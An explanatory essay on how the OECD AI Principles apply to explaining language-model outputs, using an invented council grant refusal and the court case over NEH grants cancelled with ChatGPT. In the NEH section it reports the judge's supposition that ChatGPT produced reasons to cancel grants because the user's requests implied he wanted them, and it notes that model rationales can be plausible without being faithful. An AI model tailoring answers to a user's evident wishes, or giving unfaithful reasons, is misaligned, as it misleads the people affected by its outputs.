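# Explaining the outputs of large language models to the people they affect under the OECD AI Principles

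## Why an affected person needs an explanation, and why language models are hard to explain

In AI policy, explainability means enabling people affected by an AI system's output to understand how the system produced it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, asks for this in its AI Principles so that people can challenge outputs they believe are wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to explain in this way. They produce fluent reasons on demand, but the OECD has noted that even their developers do not understand how they reach specific outputs.

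In this invented example, a woman applies to her city council for a hardship grant of £600. She explains in her letter that her employer cut her hours in March, that she has two children and owes two months' rent, and that her brother has lent her £400. A council official pastes the letter into a language model together with the council's rules. The model recommends refusing the grant and gives one reason: "The applicant has access to other support." The official signs the recommendation. The woman receives a refusal letter that quotes this reason but doesn't mention a language model.

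She needs the reason so that she knows what to dispute. If the council counted her brother's loan as support, she can answer that a loan is a debt. If it doubted the rent arrears, she can send a statement from her landlord. Without a reason, she can only send her first letter again. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, bases the moral case for explanation on people's ability to contest decisions about them. Herrera adds that this matters most where the other side holds the power, as a bank does over someone it has denied credit.

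All of this assumes that the line in the letter accurately describes the decision. It may, or it may only be a sentence that fits well after the word "refuse". The way a language model generates text doesn't let her tell which.

### From the letter to the refusal

The prompt consists of everything the official gives the model, which here is the woman's letter, the council's rules and the official's instructions. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model passes these numbers through a long stack of layers, and each layer multiplies and adds them using parameters, also called weights. A large model has billions of parameters. A training program adjusted them repeatedly until the model predicted the next token well across a huge body of text, and further training taught the model to follow instructions.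 The developer did not write individual parameters to represent concepts such as rent arrears or brothers.

The last layer gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that at the point where the recommendation is due, "refuse" scores 2.0, "approve" scores 1.2 and every other token scores far less. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 69% and 31%. At 0.5 they are about 83% and 17%, and as the temperature approaches 0 the model picks "refuse" every time. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation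 for the next token. Engineers call the draw sampling. At a temperature of 1, a hundred copies of the woman's letter would bring roughly 31 approvals.

The model generates its reason in the same loop. Once "refuse" is in the text, the model computes which tokens are likely to follow a refusal of this particular letter, and a remark about other support is a likely continuation. If "approve" had been drawn instead, the model would have given a reason for approving her, probably just as fluent. No step checks the reason against the arithmetic that favoured "refuse". Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so this text can influence the recommendation. Researchers have had to test by experiment whether it identifies what actually produced the answer.

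A model's scores can vary enough between identical runs to change who is shortlisted. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two GPT-6 models score 572 CVs against job descriptions seven times with identical instructions. For each pool of candidates, they took the five CVs with the highest average score as the reference shortlist, then counted how many of the five dropped out in any single run. About 30% of the places changed with GPT-6 Luna and about 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol, in part because the models' coarse scores produced many ties at the cut-off. The labels "fit" and "not fit" were much more stable, with 5.6% of Luna's and 1.7% of Sol's differing from the label that the same CV usually got. A grant office's decisions resemble the shortlist if its budget covers a fixed number of applicants, and the labels if it pays everyone who qualifies. In both cases, applicants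 near the cut-off are presumably the most likely to be affected.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes one prompt that was run five times on the same day on Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic. The model had to judge whether a company's file on a glucose meter met a requirement about the number of meters and measurements in a study. In three runs, it answered that it could not determine this. In the other two, it cited the same document but relied on different studies within it and reached opposite verdicts. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate their method, so it does not show how often such reversals happen. But a person who received either of those two answers would have seen a definite verdict with a citation, and no sign that the other four runs had given different answers.

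Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make outputs repeatable, although the formula implies that it should, and some models do not allow it. Ul Haq and colleagues could not use this setting because the models they tested accept only the default temperature when their reasoning mode is on. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, on an open model at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

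The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the order of the additions changes with the size of the batch, which depends on traffic. In a close case, the woman's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. Models that reason at length are especially prone to this, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a tiny difference in the early tokens can grow into a different chain of thought. Engineers can remove the effect. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts with rewritten routines, though a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. That would let someone reproduce the woman's refusal, but it wouldn't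 tell her what caused it.

### A scorecard for comparison

Suppose the council had used a scorecard that gives 30 points for a low income, 10 for each child and 20 for rent arrears, subtracts 20 for regular support from family, and awards the grant at 60 points. The woman gets 30 + 20 + 20 − 20 = 50 and misses the grant by ten points. Simple addition shows that she would have had 70 points without the deduction for family support, and she can challenge that deduction because a single loan is not regular support.

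*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) draws the same contrast between a language model and a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple questions. A lender that uses a decision tree can trace every step from an applicant's income and credit history to the verdict and tell the applicant what the steps were, which it cannot do with a language model. A scorecard can still be unfair, and twenty points may be an absurd penalty for getting help from a brother, but the woman can see the penalty and challenge it.

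The language model has no such entry. Her brother's loan goes in as a few tokens, and each layer mixes their numbers with those of the other tokens. Researchers have found some order in this. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which models worked out an intermediate fact in their early layers and used it in later ones, and others in which models skipped that fact and answered by association. In one study of the second kind, performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers had removed these shortcuts. So a model might recommend refusal because it applied the council's rule about support, or because letters that sound like hers tend to come before refusals, and the recommendation would read the same in either case.

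### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher who studies technology and society, identified three sources of opacity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of most readers, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the three are kept separate because they call for different remedies.

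When opacity comes from secrecy, the council can remove it by publishing its prompt. The council may be unwilling, and sometimes it has fair grounds. For example, it might worry that applicants would start writing their letters to suit the prompt. A simple system can be opaque in this way too. The scorecard above would not help the woman if the council kept it secret.

Disclosure is at best a partial remedy for someone without technical knowledge. A file of billions of parameters would be useless to the woman. A lawyer or an ombudsman who could read the technical record for her might help a good deal, as might a plain account of what the council asked the model to do.

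Complexity makes models hard even for experts to understand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people with the competence to understand a model may still be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to examine. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this source of opacity "cognitive mismatch", meaning that no explanation of the model's actual process would be simple enough for people to understand. If *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) is right that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a specific output, publishing everything would not help much. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) was more hopeful and proposed addressing both illiteracy and complexity by building systems that explain themselves. Language models now do that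 readily, so the difficulty has become whether their explanations are true.

Researchers disagree about how lasting this barrier is. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team once aimed mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside its models, but has now turned towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar turn by their team at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The newer work includes a tool that translates a model's internal state, which is a list of numbers, into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The tool's training does not directly reward sentences for being faithful to the model, but the researchers found the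 sentences informative when they checked.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata takes the other side, proposing as a working hypothesis that the field gave up too soon on the network's own parts. From preliminary audits of one open model, he estimates that only about 2–4% of what its neurons do is not yet understood. If that holds up, it is a large change, but someone would still have to trace how a particular letter led, through all those neurons, to a refusal.

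*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers control how opaque their systems are because they choose the algorithm. It also argues that the explainable option often performs almost as well, and that opacity can be convenient for an office that wants to avoid being held to account. Douglas, by contrast, accepts that more complex models tend to be more accurate, but he too wants fully automated decisions limited to models that people can interpret. For the hardship grant, the council could have compromised by using the model to extract the facts from the letter, letting the woman check each one, and leaving the decision to the scorecard.

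### Telling the terms apart

Transparency is the broadest of these terms. It covers disclosing that the council uses AI and how the developer built and trained the model. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow a model's internal workings, which is complete for the scorecard and slight for the language model. Explainability concerns making this particular refusal understandable to the woman who received it. A council could be transparent enough to publish a hundred pages about its AI system without helping her understand the decision about her £600.

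An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the output, and plausible if its audience finds it clear and convincing. Herrera warns that language models can give explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Suppose the line about other support is only plausible, and the model actually refused because of the odd layout of the woman's letter. She uses her one appeal to prove that the £400 was a loan, but when the official runs the letter again, the model refuses again and gives a new reason.

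Herrera distinguishes both from truthfulness, which means agreement with the facts. The explanation "The applicant has access to other support" could be faithful but false, because the model did treat the loan as support and was wrong to do so. This distinction matters to the applicant because a faithful explanation of a mistake is the best she could hope for, since it shows her the error.

She wants to use the explanation to challenge the decision, which means arguing that it is wrong and that the council should reverse it. Recourse, by contrast, means changing her own circumstances to get a better decision next time. "Apply again once you have repaid your brother" is advice about recourse. It may be useful, but it treats the refusal as correct, so an office that offers only this advice has given her no way to contest the decision.

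### Who holds what

Different parties hold different parts of the evidence about her refusal. The developer has the weights and the training records. If it keeps the weights private, as with most leading models, only the developer can look inside the model, but it doesn't know the council's rules on hardship. The council, as deployer, has the prompt, the case file and, if anyone saved it, the model's full output. Its official could put the letter through the model ten times and count the refusals, or remove the sentence about the brother and see whether the recommendation changes. The woman has only the letter of refusal, so she can't run either test, and she has no reason to ask because nobody told her about the model.

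Asylum applicants in Britain are in much the same position. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search its policy on applicants' countries. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, investigated for six months and found in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the ministry does not tell applicants when AI has summarised their case, and that its experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, applicants may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary, which the official deciding their claim reads. The ministry has not published the prompt used to generate the summaries. Of 203 summaries that the Home Office checked, 45 failed.

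## What the OECD Principles ask for, and how the text changed in 2024

The grant applicant has only a letter of refusal, while the council and the developer hold all the other information. In its AI Principles, the OECD asks organisations like these to give affected people information so that they can understand an output and challenge it. Under the original 2019 wording, people were to base their challenge on an explanation of the output. The 2024 wording separates understanding an output from challenging it. This matters for language models because a council may be able to help someone challenge a refusal that nobody can explain.

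### A political commitment

The Principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which ministers of the member countries adopted in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. The OECD has revised it twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI. In May 2024 it revised the Principles themselves, including Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability.

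By December 2023, the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered to the Recommendation, according to the *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024). By May 2024 there were 47 adherents, now including the European Union, according to an OECD press release (2024). Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation*, 2025), bringing the total to at least 48.

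The United Kingdom is a member, but that does not give the applicant a right she could enforce in court, because OECD recommendations are not legally binding. The OECD describes them as a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement them". Governments, not companies or city councils, made that commitment. The OECD only "calls on" AI actors, its term for those who play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including organisations that deploy one. A duty under the Principles is therefore one that governments have promised to promote. Binding duties come from national and European Union law. For example, the OECD's 2024 report cites Norway's Public Administration Act, which requires public bodies to explain their decisions about individuals.

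### The old and new wording

Principle 1.3 opens with a general request for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art", followed by four clauses stating its purpose.

| Purpose | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | To foster a general understanding of AI systems | Adds "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| Awareness | To make people aware of their interactions with AI systems, including at work | Unchanged |
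| Explanation | To enable affected people "to understand the outcome" | "Where feasible and useful", to tell affected people plainly which data sources, "factors, processes and/or logic" produced the output, so that they can understand it |
| Challenge | To enable adversely affected people to challenge the outcome "based on" plain information about the factors and the logic behind it | To provide information that enables adversely affected people to challenge the output |

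The awareness clause did not change, and the grant case shows a gap in it. The applicant's official interacted with the language model but she did not, so a council could read the clause literally and tell her nothing. Britain's Home Office could make the same argument about asylum applicants whose interviews it summarises with AI. In its own commentary, however, the OECD calls for disclosure whenever someone uses AI in a prediction, recommendation or decision.

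The 2024 revision widened the explanation clause. The 2019 text called for plain information about factors and logic only for people whom an output had harmed. The current clause covers everyone affected, including an applicant who receives a grant and wonders why it is smaller than she expected. It also covers "content", a word the OECD added to its definition of AI systems in 2023, so it is hard to argue that a summary of an asylum interview falls outside the Principle because it is neither a prediction nor a decision.

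At the same time, the clause is weaker in two ways. A deployer can decline to explain where explanation is not "feasible and useful", and the OECD doesn't specify who judges that. The 2019 text also called for both the factors and the logic, whereas the new text uses "and/or", so on a literal reading a deployer could now name only its data sources.

Two further changes of wording may or may not be deliberate. The 2019 text referred to the factors and logic that "served as the basis for" a decision, and the 2024 text refers to those that "led to" it. An official can adopt a reason after the event and make it the basis of a refusal, but only a faithful explanation identifies what led the model to recommend refusal. Taken strictly, the new wording therefore means that the explanation should be faithful. The OECD also replaced "outcome" with "output". For the applicant, the output is the model's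 recommendation, and the outcome she wants to reverse is the loss of £600. A council might argue that she may dispute only the recommendation, because the decision was the official's own. The 2024 report does not discuss either change, and I would not put much weight on them if the drafters were only tidying the text.

### Two readings of the revision

Suppose the applicant complains, and the council replies that nobody can explain how the model reached its recommendation. Under the 2019 text, she could have answered that the council had failed to give her the plain information it owed her about the factors and the logic. The council can now point to the words "where feasible" in the current text. On this reading, the OECD weakened the duty to explain for the systems whose outputs people find hardest to understand.

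The 2019 text tied the challenge to an explanation, so people had no basis for a challenge where no one knew the factors and logic behind an output. A deployer could also have avoided giving an explanation by arguing that explaining a language model was beyond the "state of art". Under the 2024 text, a council that cannot explain the output must still provide information that enables the person affected to challenge it.

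Such information exists even for a language model. The council could send her its hardship rules, the facts it took from her letter, the prompt and the model's full output. It could also run the letter through the model ten more times and tell her how often the model recommended refusal. If the rules define support as regular payments from family, she can show that a single loan does not count and that the refusal was therefore wrong, whatever caused the model to recommend it.

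In its 2024 report, the OECD found that Principle 1.3 remained relevant but would benefit from "some clarifications" about the information that AI actors should provide. It distinguished between information about AI systems in general, information for people affected by a system, and information for people whom its outputs affect negatively. The new clauses follow that division closely. The OECD cited generative AI as a reason for the revision as a whole, but its discussion of Principle 1.3 does not argue that language models are too opaque to explain, or give a reason for adding "where feasible and useful". The drafters may simply have been sorting the information by audience.

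The 2024 changes make it easier for deployers to avoid the explanation clause, but deployers can no longer use that exemption to avoid the challenge clause. The OECD also asks readers to consider the Principles "as a whole", which counts against a council that assumes it has no further obligations when it cannot explain an output.

The challenge clause sets no minimum for what the information must contain, and Principle 1.3 does not require anyone to hear or answer a challenge. A council could claim to have complied by printing the address of its complaints office at the foot of the refusal letter.

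### What counts as an explanation

The definition of explainability given earlier comes from the OECD's commentary on the Principle, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. The commentary adds that people should receive easy-to-understand information that lets those adversely affected challenge the outcome. This information should notably include, "to the extent practicable", the factors and logic behind the outcome. The commentary thus keeps explanation and challenge together, although the Principle now separates them.

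The OECD suggests several things that an explanation might include:

- the main factors in the decision;
- the determinant factors, meaning those that settled it;
- the data, logic or algorithm behind the specific outcome;
- the reason why similar-looking circumstances produced a different outcome.

With the scorecard described earlier, the council could provide all of these in a few lines. The main factors are income, children, arrears and family support. The deduction for family support was the deciding factor, and the list of points is the logic. A neighbour in the same circumstances but without a brother's loan would have scored 70 and received the grant.

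The council can explain much less about a decision made with the language model. It can list what was in the letter and the rules, but that doesn't show which parts counted. To look for the determinant factor, it would have to experiment, for example by deleting the sentence about the loan and running the letter again several times. Comparing similar cases is harder still. In the invented example, the model approves about 31 of every 100 identical letters at a temperature of 1. If a neighbour sent in the same letter and got the grant, the true explanation for the difference could be the random draw of a token, which would be a poor reason to refuse the applicant £600 and a strong argument for her on appeal.

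The OECD also limits what transparency requires. It does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. The OECD says that requiring explanations may compromise privacy or security, add costs that fall hardest on small companies, and, for some types of system, reduce accuracy.

How far these limits excuse the council from explaining a refusal depends on what the applicant requests. The council's prompt is a page of ordinary English, so the point about technical complexity doesn't apply, though the council might still want to keep the prompt confidential. Comparing her case with her neighbour's could reveal the neighbour's debts unless the council removed identifying details. Running one letter ten times costs very little, while having staff investigate every refusal could cost more than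 the grants. The OECD says the form of an explanation can depend on the context, including how significant the outcome is, and two months' rent is significant to the person who owes it.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

The OECD argues that explainability may reduce accuracy, because people can follow only a small number of variables and a system restricted to so few may perform worse on a complex problem. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed this as a general rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that complex models often do no better than simple ones on well-prepared data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of past offences.

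Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and whose seller keeps the formula secret. She and her colleagues used an algorithm to search for a short list of if-then rules that would predict rearrest in data from Broward County, Florida. The list used only age, sex and the number of prior offences, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could read it in a few seconds and check whether the court had counted his offences correctly.

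Rudin also gave a reason to expect such results elsewhere. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and when there are a great many of them, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. She objected to the common practice of explaining a complex model with a second, simpler one. The complex model would be unnecessary if the two always agreed, and if they sometimes disagree, the explanations are sometimes wrong and the affected person can't tell when.

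Her argument applies well to the hardship grant if the council collects the facts on a form. The decision then depends on perhaps five or six features, and a council that claimed to need a language model for accuracy would have to show that the scorecard made more mistakes. The OECD's position is consistent with this, since the OECD claims a loss of accuracy only for "some types of AI systems".

A letter is a different kind of input because it isn't divided into features. A simple model could count words, but "my brother has lent me £400" and "my brother has not lent me £400" contain nearly the same ones. Someone has to read the letter and decide what it states about family support. Under the compromise described earlier, in which a language model extracts the facts and the scorecard determines the outcome, the opacity moves from the decision to the extraction. This does less harm because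 the applicant can correct an entry such as "receives regular family support: yes". Some information would be lost, since people write about things in letters that forms don't cover.

This arrangement doesn't work where the output is prose. No short list of rules could summarise an asylum interview, so the Home Office can't use Rudin's remedy of substituting a simpler model that is equally accurate. It could instead have a person write the summary, or let the applicant compare the model's version with the transcript.

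### The OECD on language models in 2023

In 2023, a year before the revision, the OECD secretariat applied the Principles to language models in a policy paper, *AI language models*. Its discussion of Principle 1.3 is three short paragraphs long. The paper attributes the opacity of language models to the neural networks on which most of them rely, and describes this opacity as a particular problem when someone needs to challenge an outcome. *AI language models* nevertheless states in a heading that people adversely affected by a language model's outcome should be able to challenge it.

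The paper restates the definition of explainability, notes that more complex models are generally harder to explain, and moves on to safety. It doesn't propose a way to explain a single output to the person concerned, or an alternative for when explanation fails. It also doesn't consider that a deployer might ask the model to explain its output and send the answer to the applicant. This was already easy to do with ChatGPT, and it is the most obvious way for a busy office to appear to comply.

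Most of its practical suggestions concern transparency in the wider sense. It suggests that deployers disclose when they use a language model and give guidance on appropriate use. The paper praises BLOOM and OPT-175B, two models whose developers had published substantial information about them. Such information might help a researcher test the council's model, but the applicant would still not know why she was refused.

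Elsewhere the OECD raises two problems that bear on her case. People tend to trust AI recommendations "somewhat blindly", which should worry anyone whose appeal goes back to an official who signed the model's first recommendation. Finding out who contributed to a model, and with what data, can also be difficult and expensive, so it may be unclear who should answer for a mistake. To help reduce overreliance, the paper suggests AI systems that interpret or criticise the answers of other systems. It discusses these as tools for human operators, but an applicant or her adviser could also benefit from one.

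### Keeping a record

Principle 1.5, on accountability, contains a duty that a deployer can fulfil without understanding the model. The OECD asks AI actors to ensure traceability, "including in relation to datasets, processes and decisions" made during a system's lifecycle, so that it is possible to analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The definition of the lifecycle includes operating the system, so it is reasonable to read the duty as covering the official's use of the model on the letter as well as the model's training.

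For the hardship grant, a useful record would contain the letter as the model received it, the prompt, the name and version of the model, the temperature, the full output and any changes the official made. Someone could then rerun the case, count the refusals and vary the letter to see which details affect the result. If the council had kept only the signed recommendation, an investigator might be unable to do this, particularly once the developer had withdrawn that version of the model.

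Traceability was in the 2019 text too, under robustness, security and safety. The OECD moved it to accountability in 2024, explaining in its report that traceability is needed for all the values-based Principles and in every phase of a system's life. The wording hardly changed, but the new position suits affected people better. Under the old heading, an organisation could easily have treated its records as something for engineers to consult after a malfunction, whereas accountability more naturally involves keeping them to answer questions from outside.

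The duty has a qualifier like those in Principle 1.3. Traceability should be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". This is a weak excuse for not keeping records, because saving a prompt and an output requires no new research. A more serious limitation is that the OECD does not specify who may inquire. An auditor clearly could, but whether the applicant may see the record of her own case depends on other law.

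### What the OECD asks of companies

In 2026 the OECD published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which turns the Principles into practical steps for multinational enterprises. The standards of business conduct behind it are voluntary. A city council is outside the intended audience, but the company that built the council's model may well be within it, and so could a bank that refuses loans with the help of a language model.

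The guidance on explanation largely repeats the commentary on Principle 1.3, including its limits, but adds detail. Companies should provide "clear, accessible, and meaningful explanations" of automated decision-making, especially where a decision may significantly affect someone. The explanations should cover the logic, main parameters and potential outcomes at a level the average user can understand. The guidance also suggests that an explanation of an output include the type and source of the input data, an outline of how the system transforms that data, the criteria and rationale for the decision, and a disclosure that AI was involved.

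A company could supply most of this for a language model by describing the system in general terms. That would not supply the rationale for a particular decision, and the guidance has no separate advice on how to obtain a true one from a language model. If a company copied the model's own account into the space for "rationale", it would have filled in every item, but the applicant could not tell whether that account was faithful.

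The OECD addresses this advice to enterprises that take part in the AI system's lifecycle. It asks less of those that only use a system in their business, suggesting that they test its outputs and consider disclosing when AI has generated or informed them. The two groups overlap, since a company that deploys and operates a system also takes part in its lifecycle. But a bank that bought a finished product might class itself as only a user, even though the refused customer has to deal with the bank.

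The guidance has a similar gap on records. It recommends documenting data sources, code, parameters and computing requirements in enough detail to make outputs reproducible, which would help anyone trying to repeat a disputed result. But it does not list the prompt and output from each case.

The guidance goes beyond the Principles on what should happen after a complaint. Under it, companies should set up processes for people to report problems and "appeal system outcomes". If a company has caused or contributed to harm, it should try to restore the person to the position they would have been in without the harm. The options include restitution, financial compensation, an apology and guarantees that the harm will not recur, which can mean shutting the system down. If a company had run the hardship fund, restitution would mean paying the £600, and compensation might cover the fees her landlord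 charged while she waited.

The developer of the model would probably owe her less. The OECD distinguishes contributing substantially to harm from being "directly linked" to it through a business relationship. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a university access to a surveillance system for a study of productivity, and the university also uses it to monitor its employees without their consent. The company has not substantially facilitated the harm, because it had no reason to expect this use from either the stated purpose or the customer. The developer of a general-purpose model that a council uses carelessly seems in much the same position. It would be expected to press the council to provide a remedy, but not to provide one itself.

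OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that campaigned for stronger text, welcomed the guidance's risk-based approach in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, but was disappointed that the guidance "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The guidance does name places where affected people can take a complaint, including courts, ombudsmen, independent panels that audit algorithms, and National Contact Points, the government offices that handle complaints about multinational companies under the OECD's guidelines.

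## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT: a challenge that succeeded in court

The OECD's guidance includes courts among the places where affected people can take a complaint. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and institutions, worth over $100 million in total. Officials had made these decisions partly with ChatGPT, but their letters to the grantees did not mention it. Its role came out only through the lawsuit, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In May 2026 a federal court in New York overturned the cancellations, although nobody ever established why ChatGPT gave the answers it did.

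### How the government chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the federal agency that funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Outside experts, agency staff and an advisory council normally assess an application before the chair decides, and the agency almost never cancels a grant. One official with about twenty years there could recall only "a couple" of cancellations. Judge Colleen McMahon describes this practice and what replaced it in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* of 7 May 2026.

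In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each one's connection with these subjects as "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" (not applicable). They did not cancel any grants at this stage.

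On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office the president had set up to cut spending. Neither man had experience administering grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted grants into lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

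He then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that the staff had marked "N/A". Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions with a standard prompt, according to a list of exhibits published by one of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies, or ACLS (2026). The prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer in less than 120 characters, or about twenty words, starting with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. He ended by telling ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", though some of the answers in the record contain them.

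Each description was a short summary from the agency's spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications, the staff's reviews of them or the projects' websites. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" made the test very easy to meet, since most work on human culture has some connection to someone's identity. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry changed American building codes, and for a project to digitise old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra.

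Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings. ACLS notes that he labelled as DEI every grant that the staff had flagged as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists without learning that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40 of those awarded under Biden. The government cancelled 1,057 grants because they were labelled as DEI and the others because they dated from the previous administration.

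### What one rationale revealed

One of the cancelled grants was for recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses that are not part of the Hebrew Bible, such as the Book of Jubilees. They survive only in fragments, and the researchers planned to use multispectral imaging, which photographs a damaged page in different wavelengths of light to bring out faded ink. ChatGPT classified the project as DEI and gave a one-sentence rationale that linked it to "Jewish thought".

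If the researchers had been shown this sentence, they could have replied that reconstructing a two-thousand-year-old text is ordinary scholarship, or asked why Jewish thought should count against a project. They could also have seen that the rationale contained no criticism of their methods or their use of the money.

The rationale did not show how ChatGPT interpreted DEI or whether the word "Jewish" affected the answer. Fox's prompt required the verdict first, so the explanation could not have influenced it unless ChatGPT reasoned before replying, which the opinion does not record. The researchers also could not have known whether a second run would have produced a "No". Experiments have tested whether such rationales accurately describe how a model reached its answer, but nobody tested this one. Fox could have tested it in a minute by deleting the word "Jewish" and submitting the description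 again.

Some rationales were even less informative. A whaling museum wanted to design an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT replied that an inclusive experience matched DEI principles. The museum could have answered that the word referred to visitors in general. But for an edition of surviving Roman laws, the rationale was that the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". This describes the project but gives no reason, so its editors would have had nothing to rebut.

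Even with the full record, McMahon had to guess why ChatGPT answered as it did. She wrote that it had flagged a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs "apparently" because the study concerned a threatened ethnic and religious group. She also suggested that ChatGPT might have produced reasons to cancel grants because Fox's repeated requests implied that he wanted them. That is possible, but she had no direct evidence for it, and ChatGPT sometimes answered "No".

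ChatGPT flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because the series aimed to recognise their contributions. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read literature about war, explaining that the initiative "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the difference lay in the veterans' ethnicity. As a test of the model, this comparison is suggestive at best, because the two descriptions also differed in other ways. A proper test would have changed only the words "Chinese American".

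Her conclusion about the government had much firmer support. Fox had copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. When lawyers questioned him under oath about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in 1873, he agreed with ChatGPT's classification of it as DEI, saying, "It's focused on a singular race." The rationale may not have accurately explained ChatGPT's output, but the government had adopted it as its own reason, which was what the law was concerned with.

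### What the notices told grantees

The notices gave several reasons for cancellation, none of them specific to a project. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that the agency was redirecting money to further the president's agenda. This version cited an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy and did not mention DEI. DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

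The claim about compliance had no basis, because DOGE had not examined whether grantees were keeping to their terms. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international trade in antiquities. The government cancelled it on 3 April 2025, four weeks before her grant period was due to begin. Anyone in her position who believed the notice would have looked for a breach, even though she had not yet had a chance to commit one.

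The United States is an OECD member and has adhered to its AI Principles. The notices fell short of every purpose in the principle on transparency and explainability, but the lawsuit later produced much of the missing information.

| Purpose in the OECD principle | What the notice contained | What the lawsuit brought out |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding of AI systems | Nothing | Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and was unsure how it understood the term |
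| Awareness of interacting with AI | No mention of ChatGPT | The agency's acting chairman had not known about it either |
| Explanation of the output | General reasons, one of them baseless | The prompt, the descriptions and ChatGPT's rationales |
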